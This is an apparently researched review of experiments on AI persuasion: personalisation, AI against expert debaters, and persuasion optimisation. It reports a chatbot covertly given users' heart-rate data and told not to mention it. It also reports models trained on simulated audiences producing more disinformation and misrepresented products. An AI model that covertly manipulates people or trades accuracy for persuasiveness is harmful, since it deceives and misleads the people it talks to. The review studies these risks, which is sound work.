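The strongest claim for AI personalisation rests on a figure of 81.2% from the experiment by Salvi and colleagues. Between December 2023 and April 2024, 900 Americans each debated either another participant or GPT-4 online, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The short debates had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. The researchers assigned sides at random, so many people argued for something they did not believe.

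In half the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to "astutely use this information" to make its arguments more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

The 81.2% is an increase in odds. Suppose half of the people who debated a human finished above a certain level of agreement with their opponent, which means odds of 1 to 1. An 81.2% increase makes the odds 1.812 to 1, a probability of 64.4%. The table compares each type of opponent with a human who had no personal data.

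| Opponent | Change in odds of higher agreement | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The headline figure compares GPT-4 with data to a human without data, so it combines the effect of changing the persuader with the effect of supplying the data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without data isolates the effect of personalisation. The odds were 48.7% higher with data, but the margin of error runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher.

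The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04). In *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported a calculation error. The correct p-value is 0.07, and they withdrew the claim that GPT-4 with personal data strongly outperforms GPT-4 without it. They now say this comparison cannot conclusively establish a benefit from personalisation.

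Even after the correction, the personal data may have helped. The experiment's best estimate is still an increase of 48.7%, which would be a large gain if real. But only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4. Judging from the margin of error, an experiment would need about 350 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of that size.

It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the personal facts. In a text analysis, its debating style was almost the same with and without them. Salvi and colleagues suspect that it changed the issues it raised rather than its language, but they have not tested this. Human debaters gained no measurable advantage from the same facts, perhaps because they got no extra time to read them.

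By a simpler analysis, GPT-4 with data moved people 0.36 points further than a human without data did, equivalent to 9 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The size of this effect is hard to compare with results from other experiments because this one had no group that skipped the debate. In every type of debate except those against GPT-4 with data, participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue, so some of GPT-4's advantage may have come from stopping people persuading themselves.

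Later researchers have treated the 81.2% as a measure of the effect of personalisation. Dalmiere and colleagues used it to decide how many participants they needed and described it as an increase in "the probability of persuasion with personalization". In their experiment, every text written by a language model used the reader's profile, so they could not measure what the profiles added.

The debates get so much attention partly because there are few similar experiments. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) searched the literature up to May 2025 for studies that directly compared models with human persuaders. Only one of the 12 comparisons that met their criteria involved personalisation, and it came from these debates.

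### Tailored messages against generic ones

An earlier, larger experiment compared tailored messages with generic ones. Hackenburg and Margetts recruited 8,587 Americans in July 2023 and had GPT-4 write messages for them live, each arguing for a position on one of four issues. Most participants (64%) read a message tailored to between one and nine of their own attributes, from a list of ten that covered demographics and politics. Another 16% read a generic message, which GPT-4 wrote with instructions to be as persuasive as possible but without personal data. A further 10% read a message tailored to attributes they did not have, and the remaining 10% read nothing. The table gives the effects in percentage points, relative to the group that read nothing.

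| Issue | Generic | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to false attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, but the gap could easily be chance (p = 0.23). Based on a calculation from that p-value, the true effect of tailoring was probably between a loss of 3.6 points and a gain of 0.8. On China and NATO, the generic messages were significantly better. Tailoring looked best on digital privacy, but even there the gain was not statistically significant. Messages tailored to false attributes did just as well on that topic, so accurate data cannot explain the gain.

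More data did not help much either. Each extra attribute added an estimated 0.13 points, which was not distinguishable from zero, and no single attribute worked better than the others. People aged 46 and over responded more to tailoring than younger people did. The researchers checked several traits and found no other significant difference, so this may be a chance result.

Participants' answers suggest that GPT-4 did use the attributes, but not very noticeably. People who read a correctly tailored message were about 4 points more likely than the others to say it would persuade someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. They were also 3 points more likely than readers of the generic message to think an AI had written their message.

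Argyle and colleagues reached a similar result in two experiments in May 2024, each with more than 1,800 Americans. One was about immigration and the other about teachers expressing their political views in class. GPT-4's messages and conversations shifted people's views by about 2.5 to 4 points, and tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. The researchers report that they could have detected a difference of 2 points or more, so tailoring could still add a smaller gain.

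Their analysis of the texts suggests this is because GPT-4 made much the same case to everyone in different words. One-sentence summaries of the main arguments in the tailored and generic messages overlapped heavily. Messages A and B in the formula were therefore almost the same, which left little for targeting to add. In later experiments on prompts and training, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that microtargeting added little.

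Personality may be a better basis for tailoring than demographics. Simchon and colleagues found a small advantage for political ads tailored to people's personalities. In three studies, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues found that such ads kept an advantage when a pop-up warned people about the targeting (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, 2025). In four studies with 1,788 people, ChatGPT messages tailored to personal profiles had more influence than untailored ones (Matz and others, 2024, as summarised by Dalmiere and colleagues).

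Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, accept that their result does not show that personalisation is ineffective. They tested one model with one style of prompt, and expect other experiments to find some advantage. Their result is strong evidence about demographic tailoring of a single short message by a 2023 model, but weaker evidence about anything else.

### Right traits and wrong traits

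Some studies compare a message that fits the reader with one meant for somebody else. The difference in effect includes the harm of a bad fit as well as the benefit of a good one. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, correct tailoring had an effect 1.7 points larger than false tailoring, though this gap could also be due to chance. Without generic messages for comparison, the data would have looked like mild support for personalisation.

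That problem affects the test of personality-tailored phone ads in *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025). The paper dates from December 2025, but this test first appeared in 2024 and used GPT-3.5, which was already an old model. Each of 400 American workers rated one of four single-line ads, then took a personality test. People had written two of the ads and GPT-3.5 the other two. Each pair had one ad aimed at people high in openness (an interest in new ideas) and one aimed at people high in neuroticism (a tendency to worry or feel overwhelmed).

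People high in openness rated GPT-3.5's openness ad 4.14 out of 5, while other people rated it 3.71. The two groups' stated intention to buy the phone differed by a similar amount. The neuroticism ad did no better with the people it was aimed at. Their intention to buy averaged 3.77, compared with 4.15 for others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These figures compare different people reading the same ad. People high in openness may be keener on new phones regardless of the ad. When participants later saw all four ads together, 58% chose one of the two openness ads, so an advertiser might have done well by showing an openness ad to everybody. The experiment had no generic ad for comparison, so this question remains open.

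*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured donations of real money, though the amounts were tiny. Participants read six short social media posts, each asking for money for a different cancer charity, and could keep a 10-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. People and GPT-4.5 wrote the posts, either for a general audience or for one of 24 profiles that combined age, gender, political leaning and religiosity. Each participant saw all three kinds of message: personalised, generic and falsely personalised.

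In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalised posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones, while posts personalised for the wrong profile raised less. The second experiment, with 642 people, used new human writers, who wrote the personalised posts for people like themselves and competed for a $10 prize. Personalised posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for wrongly personalised ones. The gain over generic posts was 23%, or about a quarter of a cent per post.

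GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments, so the different result must come from the new human posts, the new participants or chance. Participants in the second experiment rated GPT-4.5's personalised posts no more persuasive than its generic ones (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), but rated its falsely personalised posts lower, at 4.55. Messages tailored using bad data could therefore be less persuasive than generic ones.

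The fixed bonus makes the gain hard to apply to real fundraising. Money given to one charity could not go to the other five, so a personalised post could gain at the expense of a generic one on the same page. If every charity personalised its appeals, some of that advantage would cancel out.

### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

Unlike age or party, a person's reactions change during a conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade better if it covertly received signals from a person's body. Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations of 6 to 8 minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had stated earlier.

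In two of the conversations, the model received a summary of these measurements with each reply. It also received instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. In the other two, it received neither. The researchers told participants about the sensing only after the second conversation.

Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at an average of 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without. Across all four conversations, sensing was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points on the seven-point agreement scale. That is about 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale, but with so few people the margin of error runs from 1 to 18. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with sensing and 26% of those without.

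The bodily signals may not explain these gains. The researchers switched on the signals and the instructions together, so the instructions alone might have made the chatbot more persuasive. With sensing on, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% when sensing was off. Perhaps the chatbot persuaded better because it asked fewer questions and made more assertions, which it could do without a sensor.

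In a preliminary test by Wei and colleagues, judges saw signs that replies adapted to emotion in almost every case when the model had both the signals and the instructions, in 15% of cases with the instructions alone and in 3% with the signals alone. The model clearly reacted to the combination, but this does not show that it identified anyone's emotions correctly. A better experiment would keep the instructions and give the model another person's heart rate in half of the conversations.

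After the researchers disclosed the sensing, the gap in persuasiveness ratings narrowed from 1.42 points to 0.33 and was no longer significant. Since disclosure always came halfway through, the change could also reflect the order of the conversations. One participant knew the chatbot was using the signals but could not tell how.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from their baselines, because an easy baseline makes personalisation look powerful. Caffier and colleagues cite a preprint in which personalised chatbot conversations led to higher donations than unpersonalised conversations on an unrelated topic. This mostly shows the effect of a chatbot bringing up donating at all. A human without personal data, as in the debates, is a harder baseline, but the comparison still mixes the effect of personalisation with the effect of replacing a human with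 a model. The best generic message that the same model can write is a harder baseline still, and gains over it have been small or absent.

The gains from optimisation and personalisation therefore can't simply be added together. Prompt searches and training also improve generic messages, and if they find one like message C, which works well on everyone, they reduce what targeting can add. Tailoring may also use up space in a short message. In 200 words, a passage chosen to suit a retired teacher could displace a stronger fact that would have persuaded most people, including teachers.

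Participants in these experiments mostly reported their own traits, so the model had more reliable information than it would get by inferring them from posts. But accurate information helps only if the model can correctly infer a person's views from it. Hackenburg and Margetts cite an evaluation of nine models in which none accurately reproduced the political opinions of 22 US demographic groups, and prompting did little to improve this. They also suggest that training on human feedback may push models towards the most common view in each group. A Democrat who disagrees with most Democrats would then get a message tailored to views they don't hold.

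Some topics leave less room for persuasion than others. Support for renewable energy was already so high that no version of GPT-4's message made a measurable difference. In the debates by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 with personal data was clearly more persuasive than humans on topics where people had weak or moderate opinions. On topics with strong opinions, the estimate was still 64.2% higher odds, but the margin of error included zero. This could reflect a smaller sample as easily as stronger resistance.

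How much personalisation appears to add can also depend on what a study measures. A tailored message may feel more relevant and get a higher rating without changing the reader's beliefs any more than a generic one would. A participant in the headset study told Wei and colleagues that the chatbot's points were "quite valid" but had not changed their mind.

### What long histories could add

None of these experiments gave the persuader more than a profile, some sensor readings and a few minutes of conversation, so they are weak evidence about an assistant that remembers months of someone's questions, plans and worries. They do suggest that giving a persuader more facts of the same kind is not enough to make it more persuasive, since nine demographic and political attributes worked no better than one.

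A long conversation history contains information that a demographic profile lacks. Two people with the same age, religion and party may oppose a tax for unrelated reasons, one because it would cost the family business money and the other because they distrust the government. Neither reason would appear in the profile, but both might come up in a year of conversations. A model with access to those conversations could give each person a different argument instead of rewording the same one. Salvi and colleagues expect stronger effects from personality traits and moral values than from the six basic facts they used, and Hackenburg and Margetts think personalisation may help more in conversations than in single messages.

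Some evidence suggests that personalised conversations can have lasting effects. Caffier and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello and others in which such conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% among 2,190 believers, and the effect lasted two months. But that figure is for the conversations as a whole, so it does not show how much the personalisation contributed.

An assistant could also learn by trying different approaches on the same person, but one person provides data slowly. Suppose someone's ratings vary with an SD of 10 points from one occasion to the next, for reasons unrelated to the assistant. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, distinguishing two approaches that differ by 2 points would take 400 conversations using each approach, or more than two years at one conversation a day. A 5-point difference would take 64 using each, or about four months. The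 assistant would probably have to combine what it learned from many similar people, so it would again have to work out who is similar.

A company that runs an assistant could test whether memory makes it more persuasive. It could recruit volunteers who have used the assistant for months and randomly assign each one to a persuasive conversation in which the assistant can use the volunteer's own history, a stranger's history or no history. Comparing the first and last groups would show whether memory helps. The group with a stranger's history would show whether the facts have to be true of the volunteer, or whether having any person's history makes the assistant more persuasive.

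## Whether AI out-persuades expert humans, and why

Even without using any personal data, an AI persuader may do better than a human, depending on which humans it competes with. Until 2026, researchers mostly compared models with crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, or with ready-made texts such as public health messages, and the results were mixed.

### The record before 2026

Hölbling and colleagues averaged the 12 comparisons between language models and humans that they found up to May 2025, which came from seven studies with 17,422 participants. Models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.09. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference is half a point, and the upper end of the margin is about 2 points.

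The average hides real differences between the results, since sampling error explains only about a quarter of the variation. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single message, and in five of those the model was GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed model, topic and format together, models did better against humans in conversations than in single messages, by about half a standard deviation. But with that many factors and only 12 results, such patterns can easily appear by chance.

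*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest behind one of the 12 results. Participants answered ten two-choice quiz questions for a reward while a persuader in a chat window tried to steer them towards an assigned answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Human persuaders earned money when the participant chose that answer. Participants chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when the assigned answer was right and 10.3 when it was wrong.

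The lead started at about 13 points and shrank by about 1 point per question, which would leave 4 points by the tenth. Quiz takers seem to have learned from noticing when Claude was wrong. After a question on which Claude argued for the wrong answer and the quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident in the right one, compliance dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no clear overall lead over the humans, although Liu and colleagues had to reuse the human results from the first experiment.

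Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans 14, but length did not clearly explain Claude's lead. Liu and colleagues tested several features of the text together, and only Claude's use of words such as "completely" and "totally" accounted for part of the lead. They suggest that Claude may have persuaded people by sounding certain. However, DeepSeek used such words even more often and was less persuasive overall.

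*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, in 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. Five raters judged each debate without knowing who had written what. The model won 51.2% of the verdicts and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. It scored higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on how convincing and original its arguments were.

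None of this supported the PsyPost headline *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*. The article reported on the debates by Salvi and colleagues, in which GPT-4's opponents were ordinary participants, not experts.

### Champions, canvassers and crowd workers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set out to recruit much stronger human opponents for the AI. Their study first appeared in June as *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, and the November revision added a follow-up survey. It reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. Three concerned ten UK policy stances, such as raising the state pension age and banning social media for under-16s, and the fourth concerned donations.

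The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers did not tell persuadees whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

The weakest human group was a representative sample of UK crowd workers. To find more persuasive ones, the researchers ran a four-round elimination tournament in which 1,154 crowd workers held 9,475 conversations over three weeks. They invited roughly the top tenth to compete against AI. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which stances they could argue most persuasively, and all the other groups had to argue the same stances. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm, and the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations for various causes.

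The four best persuaders in each of the three stronger groups won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The debaters and the tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, which was £15 multiplied by the ratio of their persuasive effect to AI's. A debater half as persuasive as AI would earn £7.50, and the actual average was about £8.50. The table gives effects and leads in percentage points.

| Persuaders | Number | Base pay per hour | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
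|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

These leads come from a statistical model that pools the three policy experiments and estimates AI's effect at about 12.9 points. A second model estimates the effect separately for each experiment. AI did better than its overall average in the experiment with the debaters, so its lead over them is 6.0 points in the second model, rather than 4.6. The 4.6 can be compared with the leads over the other groups in the table, and the 6.0 with the results of coaching.

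Some individuals might out-persuade AI even if the average person doesn't, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, compared with AI's average of 13.9. Because most people held fewer than 25 conversations, the statistical model moved individual estimates towards the group's average to allow for luck. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were statistically significantly higher than AI's, but chance alone would have produced about 16 such results if everyone had been exactly as good as AI.

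The debaters differed too little for the model to detect any variation in skill, so the researchers assumed an SD of 0.7 points. On that assumption, even the best of 1,000 such debaters would be only about 2.3 points above average, at 10.6. Selecting people did help at the lower end, where the tournament winners were 2.5 points more persuasive than random laypeople, though the winners were also better paid.

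AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was largest among people who initially opposed the stance. It led by 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and by 3.7 at the 75th, partly because people who already agree have less room to increase their agreement.

The canvassers earned nearly six times as much per hour as the tournament winners but were no more persuasive, which is a reason for caution about the word "expert". Perhaps many of a canvasser's skills, such as using tone of voice or reading a face, are of no use in a text chat.

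The chat software also hindered the humans. It blocked copying and pasting, to keep out AI-generated text, and stopped people typing while they waited for a reply. Even a debater with 8 hours of research had to write every message from scratch. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made people slower than they would be where they can paste in prepared answers. They also point out that all the human persuaders were strangers to the persuadee, and AI may not out-persuade a doctor or friend whom the person already trusts.

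### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. The coaching tool let them chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its prompt. It also showed them their own transcripts, marked with how far each conversation had moved the persuadee. At any point in a transcript, they could see what the AI would have written in their place. This resembles GEPA's loop of records, scores and revisions, except that a human does the revising.

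After coaching, the debaters wrote more like the AI. Their messages became 19% longer, and they made about 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation, an increase of 54%. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (margin of error −0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. In the second model, AI's lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after. Some of that change must have other causes, such as which debaters chose to return.

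The same experiment included an AI limited to human speed and message length. Elite debaters had averaged about 54 words and 95 seconds per reply. Without those limits, the AI averaged 294 words and answered almost instantly. At the debaters' speed, a person would need more than eight minutes to write a reply that long.

Adding a delay was easy, but the models did not stick to a word limit. Some kept writing too much and others too little. The researchers therefore set a new target for each model every day:

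target for the day = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already completed. Suppose E is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations. The next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. If the model averages 45 words over the remaining conversations, its overall average will be 51.

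Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points (margin of error 2.8 to 5.5). This eliminated its lead over the coached debaters, as the estimated difference was 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7. Because software randomly assigned persuadees to the limited or unlimited AI, this is good evidence that writing more, and faster, caused most or all of the AI's lead over the best humans in the study. It doesn't show whether length or speed mattered more, because the limits changed both at once.

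### What the number of claims explains

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra text persuades because it contains more information. The AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. Persuadees' ratings also fit this explanation. They rated the limited AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they felt they had learned. Their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well they felt understood fell by about half as much, and the limited AI seemed more human to them.

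The researchers compared the number of claims with the persuasive effect across four groups of people and nine versions of AI. The number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, explained 89% of the variation in effect, a correlation of about 0.94. If these 13 conditions were independent, the margin of error would run from roughly 0.82 to 0.98, so the pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance. The four human groups alone are much weaker evidence, because four unrelated pairs of numbers would show a correlation that strong about 6% of the time.

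A correlation across conditions can't show that making more claims caused the persuasion. Conditions with more claims also had longer messages, and the AI versions without limits also replied faster. The debaters who made more claims than random laypeople had better pay, more preparation and years of practice in argument. Any of these differences could have raised both the number of claims and the persuasive effect. The correlation also doesn't show that adding ten claims to a particular conversation would make it more persuasive.

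The debaters' figures allow a rough check. Coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies about 3 claims before coaching and 4.6 after. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, each doubling of claims adds the same number of points. Going from the uncoached debaters (3 claims, 8.3 points) to the free AI (37 claims, 13.9 points) takes about 3.6 doublings, so each is worth about 1.5 points. At that rate, coaching should have added about 1 point, which matches the observed gain.

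The limited AI fits less well. With 12 claims, it should have had an effect of about 11.4 points, but its effect was 9.7, matching the coached debaters. It made more than twice as many claims as they did, in slightly shorter messages. Perhaps 12 claims are too many to explain properly in so few words, people lost interest during the delays, or the debaters used each claim more effectively.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested that last possibility by comparing AI with people after adjusting for the number of claims. With the limited AI included, the estimate favoured people by 1.4 points (margin of error −0.1 to 3.0). Without it, the estimate favoured AI by 0.9 points, and the margin of error again included zero. So there is no sign that AI uses information more skilfully than a good debater, and a hint that it does so less skilfully. To separate the effect of claims from the effects of length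 and speed, an experiment could have the AI write long messages with few facts, or send its usual messages after a 90-second wait.

### Raising money for Save the Children

In the fourth experiment, persuaders tried to get people to donate to the charity Save the Children. After a conversation of about ten minutes, each person could give any part of a £1 bonus. Eighteen canvassers from the same firm competed against Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers chose this charity because the canvassers knew it best. The firm's team had raised £824,297 for it between 2016 and 2023. Claude's prompt included an instruction to give concrete facts about what donations achieve.

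People who talked to Claude gave 17.2 pence more than people who had a neutral conversation, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more. Claude's lead was 10.8 pence, with a margin of error from 6.4 to 15.1. Hackenburg and colleagues describe Claude as nearly three times as effective, but that ratio is much less certain than the lead, because the margin of error for the canvassers' effect runs from about zero to 12.8 pence. Claude persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

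The result shows that AI's advantage extends beyond ratings on a screen, but the stakes were low. Persuadees earned about £12 an hour, so £1 was five minutes' pay, and they had just received it. The firm's earlier donors to the charity had given about £36 each. Persuading someone to give that much of their own money, or to sign up for a monthly payment, could require trust that a ten-minute text chat does not build.

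It is also unclear why Claude raised more. The experiment had no version of Claude limited to human speed, so it can't show whether volume was the cause again. Hackenburg and colleagues give some reason to doubt it, citing their earlier finding that information-dense conversations are less effective at getting people to take political action. Persuadees rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques in the questionnaire, although its prompt mentioned only one. The largest gap was for helping people plan how to act. Claude may have used all these techniques, or people who enjoyed the conversation may have given it high marks for everything.

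### Ten months later

AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the follow-up survey in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations in the first two experiments and five months after those in the third. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave.

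An effect of 1.9 points is notable months after a single 14-minute conversation. It is about as large as the effects Hewitt and colleagues found immediately after people watched a campaign ad, though those concerned vote choice rather than policy. The follow-up was not preregistered, and the people who responded to it may differ from those who did not.

AI's lead over experts matters much less on this timescale. If the debaters' effect shrank in proportion to AI's, it would have fallen from 8.3 points to 1.2, leaving AI ahead by 0.7. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting a gap that small would take about 20,000 people per group, or more than 7,000 after adjusting for earlier ratings, and the whole study had 6,923 persuadees. A campaign choosing between AI and skilled debaters for an election ten months away could therefore largely ignore the difference in persuasiveness and decide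 on cost.

### How much of the lead came from optimisation

The policy experiments used the information strategy that had done best in earlier experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, and no automatic search produced the AI's prompt. The 2026 study's description of its AI persuaders also mentions no personal data about the people being persuaded. The models apparently outdid champion debaters without automated prompt optimisation or a profile of the listener, so a lead over experts is not in itself evidence that either is powerful.

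Even the choice of strategy probably explains only part of the lead. If it added 2.3 points here, as it did in the earlier experiments, models told only to be persuasive would still have led the debaters by about 2 points and the canvassers by about 3.6. Most of the advantage over the canvassers would then come from the models as their developers released them.

It isn't clear how much further a prompt search could take this approach. At 1.5 points per doubling, going from 37 claims to 74 would add about as much as going from 3 to 6. If the AI reached 74 claims by writing more, its replies would be nearly 600 words long. Few people would read several replies of that length in a chat, and a search that scored only finished conversations would leave out the people who quit.

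Prompt optimisation may have more to gain when messages have to be short. At 51 words per message, the AI only tied with coached debaters, using a strategy chosen for conversations without such a limit. The best strategy for a text message could be quite different, such as giving one well-chosen fact instead of several compressed ones. An optimiser that gave AI a clear lead over experts at that length would be better evidence of skill than another gain from longer messages.

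### Is volume a skill?

Tadepalli calls frontier models superhuman at persuasion "on paper" and cites this study. Whether that is accurate depends on whether writing five times as much, almost instantly, counts as being good at persuasion.

One argument against the claim that AI out-persuades expert humans is that it was no more persuasive than coached debaters when limited to their writing speed and length, even though it still made more claims. Without those limits, AI wrote more than five times as many words per turn, so the comparison measured output as well as ability. The humans might also have closed some of the gap with ordinary office tools and more staff. A campaign would let its staff paste in prepared answers and could have several people research and type for each conversation, but the experiment allowed neither.

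Making many claims can also persuade people for bad reasons. In a column that Investor.bg published in Bulgarian as *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда* ("AI bots have become frighteningly good at political propaganda"), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson compares the models' approach to the "Gish gallop", a debating tactic of making so many claims so quickly that nobody can sort through them. Few people would call a speaker who wins this way a great persuader, because the audience has been worn down rather than convinced.

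Defenders of the AI can reply that competitive debaters train to produce relevant facts quickly, which is why Hackenburg and colleagues recruited them. Answering a stranger's message with several relevant facts, on any of ten policies, takes knowledge and comprehension, and the debaters did this far more slowly even after 8 hours of research. Chess programs also win largely by examining far more positions than a person can, and people still call their play superhuman. Limiting the AI to 51 words every 92 seconds takes away part of its ability, which shows where its advantage comes from but doesn't make that advantage less real.

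The second argument is stronger for predicting who will win a text conversation, because the persuadee reads what the AI actually writes, even though a slower AI would have done no better than a debater. By the usual definition, these models surpass experts in text. The first argument is better for judging what the models might do next, because the advantage of producing more text has a natural limit. A reader can take in only so much, and a spoken reply of 294 words takes about two minutes whether a person or a machine says it.

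These experiments give little support to the stronger claim that AI persuasion is qualitatively superhuman. AI moved average opinion by 13 points, compared with 8 for debaters, and used a method that debaters already knew. The study also did not test anyone like Linch's examples of peak human persuasion, such as Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political conversation. That ability might not help at all when typing messages of 54 words to a stranger who does not know who is writing.

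## What optimising for persuasion does to accuracy, and the limits set on it

AI's lead over champion debaters seems to come from the number of claims it makes, and a false claim persuades as well as a true one if the listener can't tell them apart. A search for more persuasive messages therefore does nothing to keep them true unless someone makes accuracy part of the score.

Suppose a model drafts two appeals. One cites a real statistic and shifts readers' opinions by 8 points, and the other cites an invented one and shifts them by 8.5. A search that scores only persuasion keeps the appeal with the invented statistic and bases the next drafts on it. Even if invented statistics were no more persuasive than real ones, errors could build up, because nothing in the search removes them.

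Optimising for persuasion can reduce accuracy at several stages, none of which includes a fact-check. A prompt that asks for as many facts as possible may lead a model to make some up. A reward model trained on changes of opinion may score a false reply above a true one, and training on the most persuasive messages can lead the model to repeat their errors.

Competition can limit the loss of accuracy. In an example run of DebateQD, deception prompts ended with the highest ratings, but in another run Reedi and colleagues found that higher-rated prompts also led the judge to the right answer more often (a correlation of 0.89). The deliberately inept prompts probably strengthened that correlation. Still, each debater faced an opponent that had read the same story and could point out false claims, whereas people usually see an advertisement without anyone there to challenge it.

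### Training on simulated customers and voters

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when models compete for an audience's approval. They trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to sell products, campaign for election candidates and post about the news.

For each product description, candidate biography or news article, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini then simulated 20 people with different life stories, who each commented on the messages and chose one. The researchers trained the model to imitate the message the majority chose. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the comments, which show whether a message worked and why.

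The models had instructions to stay truthful, but the simulated customers read only the sales pitches, not the product description, so they could not penalise invented features.

After the second version of the training, the models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of head-to-head contests against their untrained versions, where 50% would mean no improvement. GPT-4o compared 1,024 messages per task with their sources and flagged problems. The table shows the percentage of messages flagged before and after this training.

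| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

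Nine of the ten rates rose. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Another post raised a bombing's death toll from "at least 78" to 80.

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation, from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's social media posts. Most of the other changes are small. For example, Llama misrepresented the product in about three more pitches out of 1,024. By a rough calculation, Qwen's rise in social media disinformation is the only increase in the table that clearly exceeds chance on its own. The main evidence for a general effect is that so many of the rates moved in the same direction.

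That pattern was weaker when El and Zou repeated the training with simulated people defined by age, education and income instead of life stories. The models became about as persuasive as before or more so. Populist rhetoric and misrepresented products increased again, by almost a fifth on average, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. How much honesty declines therefore depends on the audience as well as on the pressure to win.

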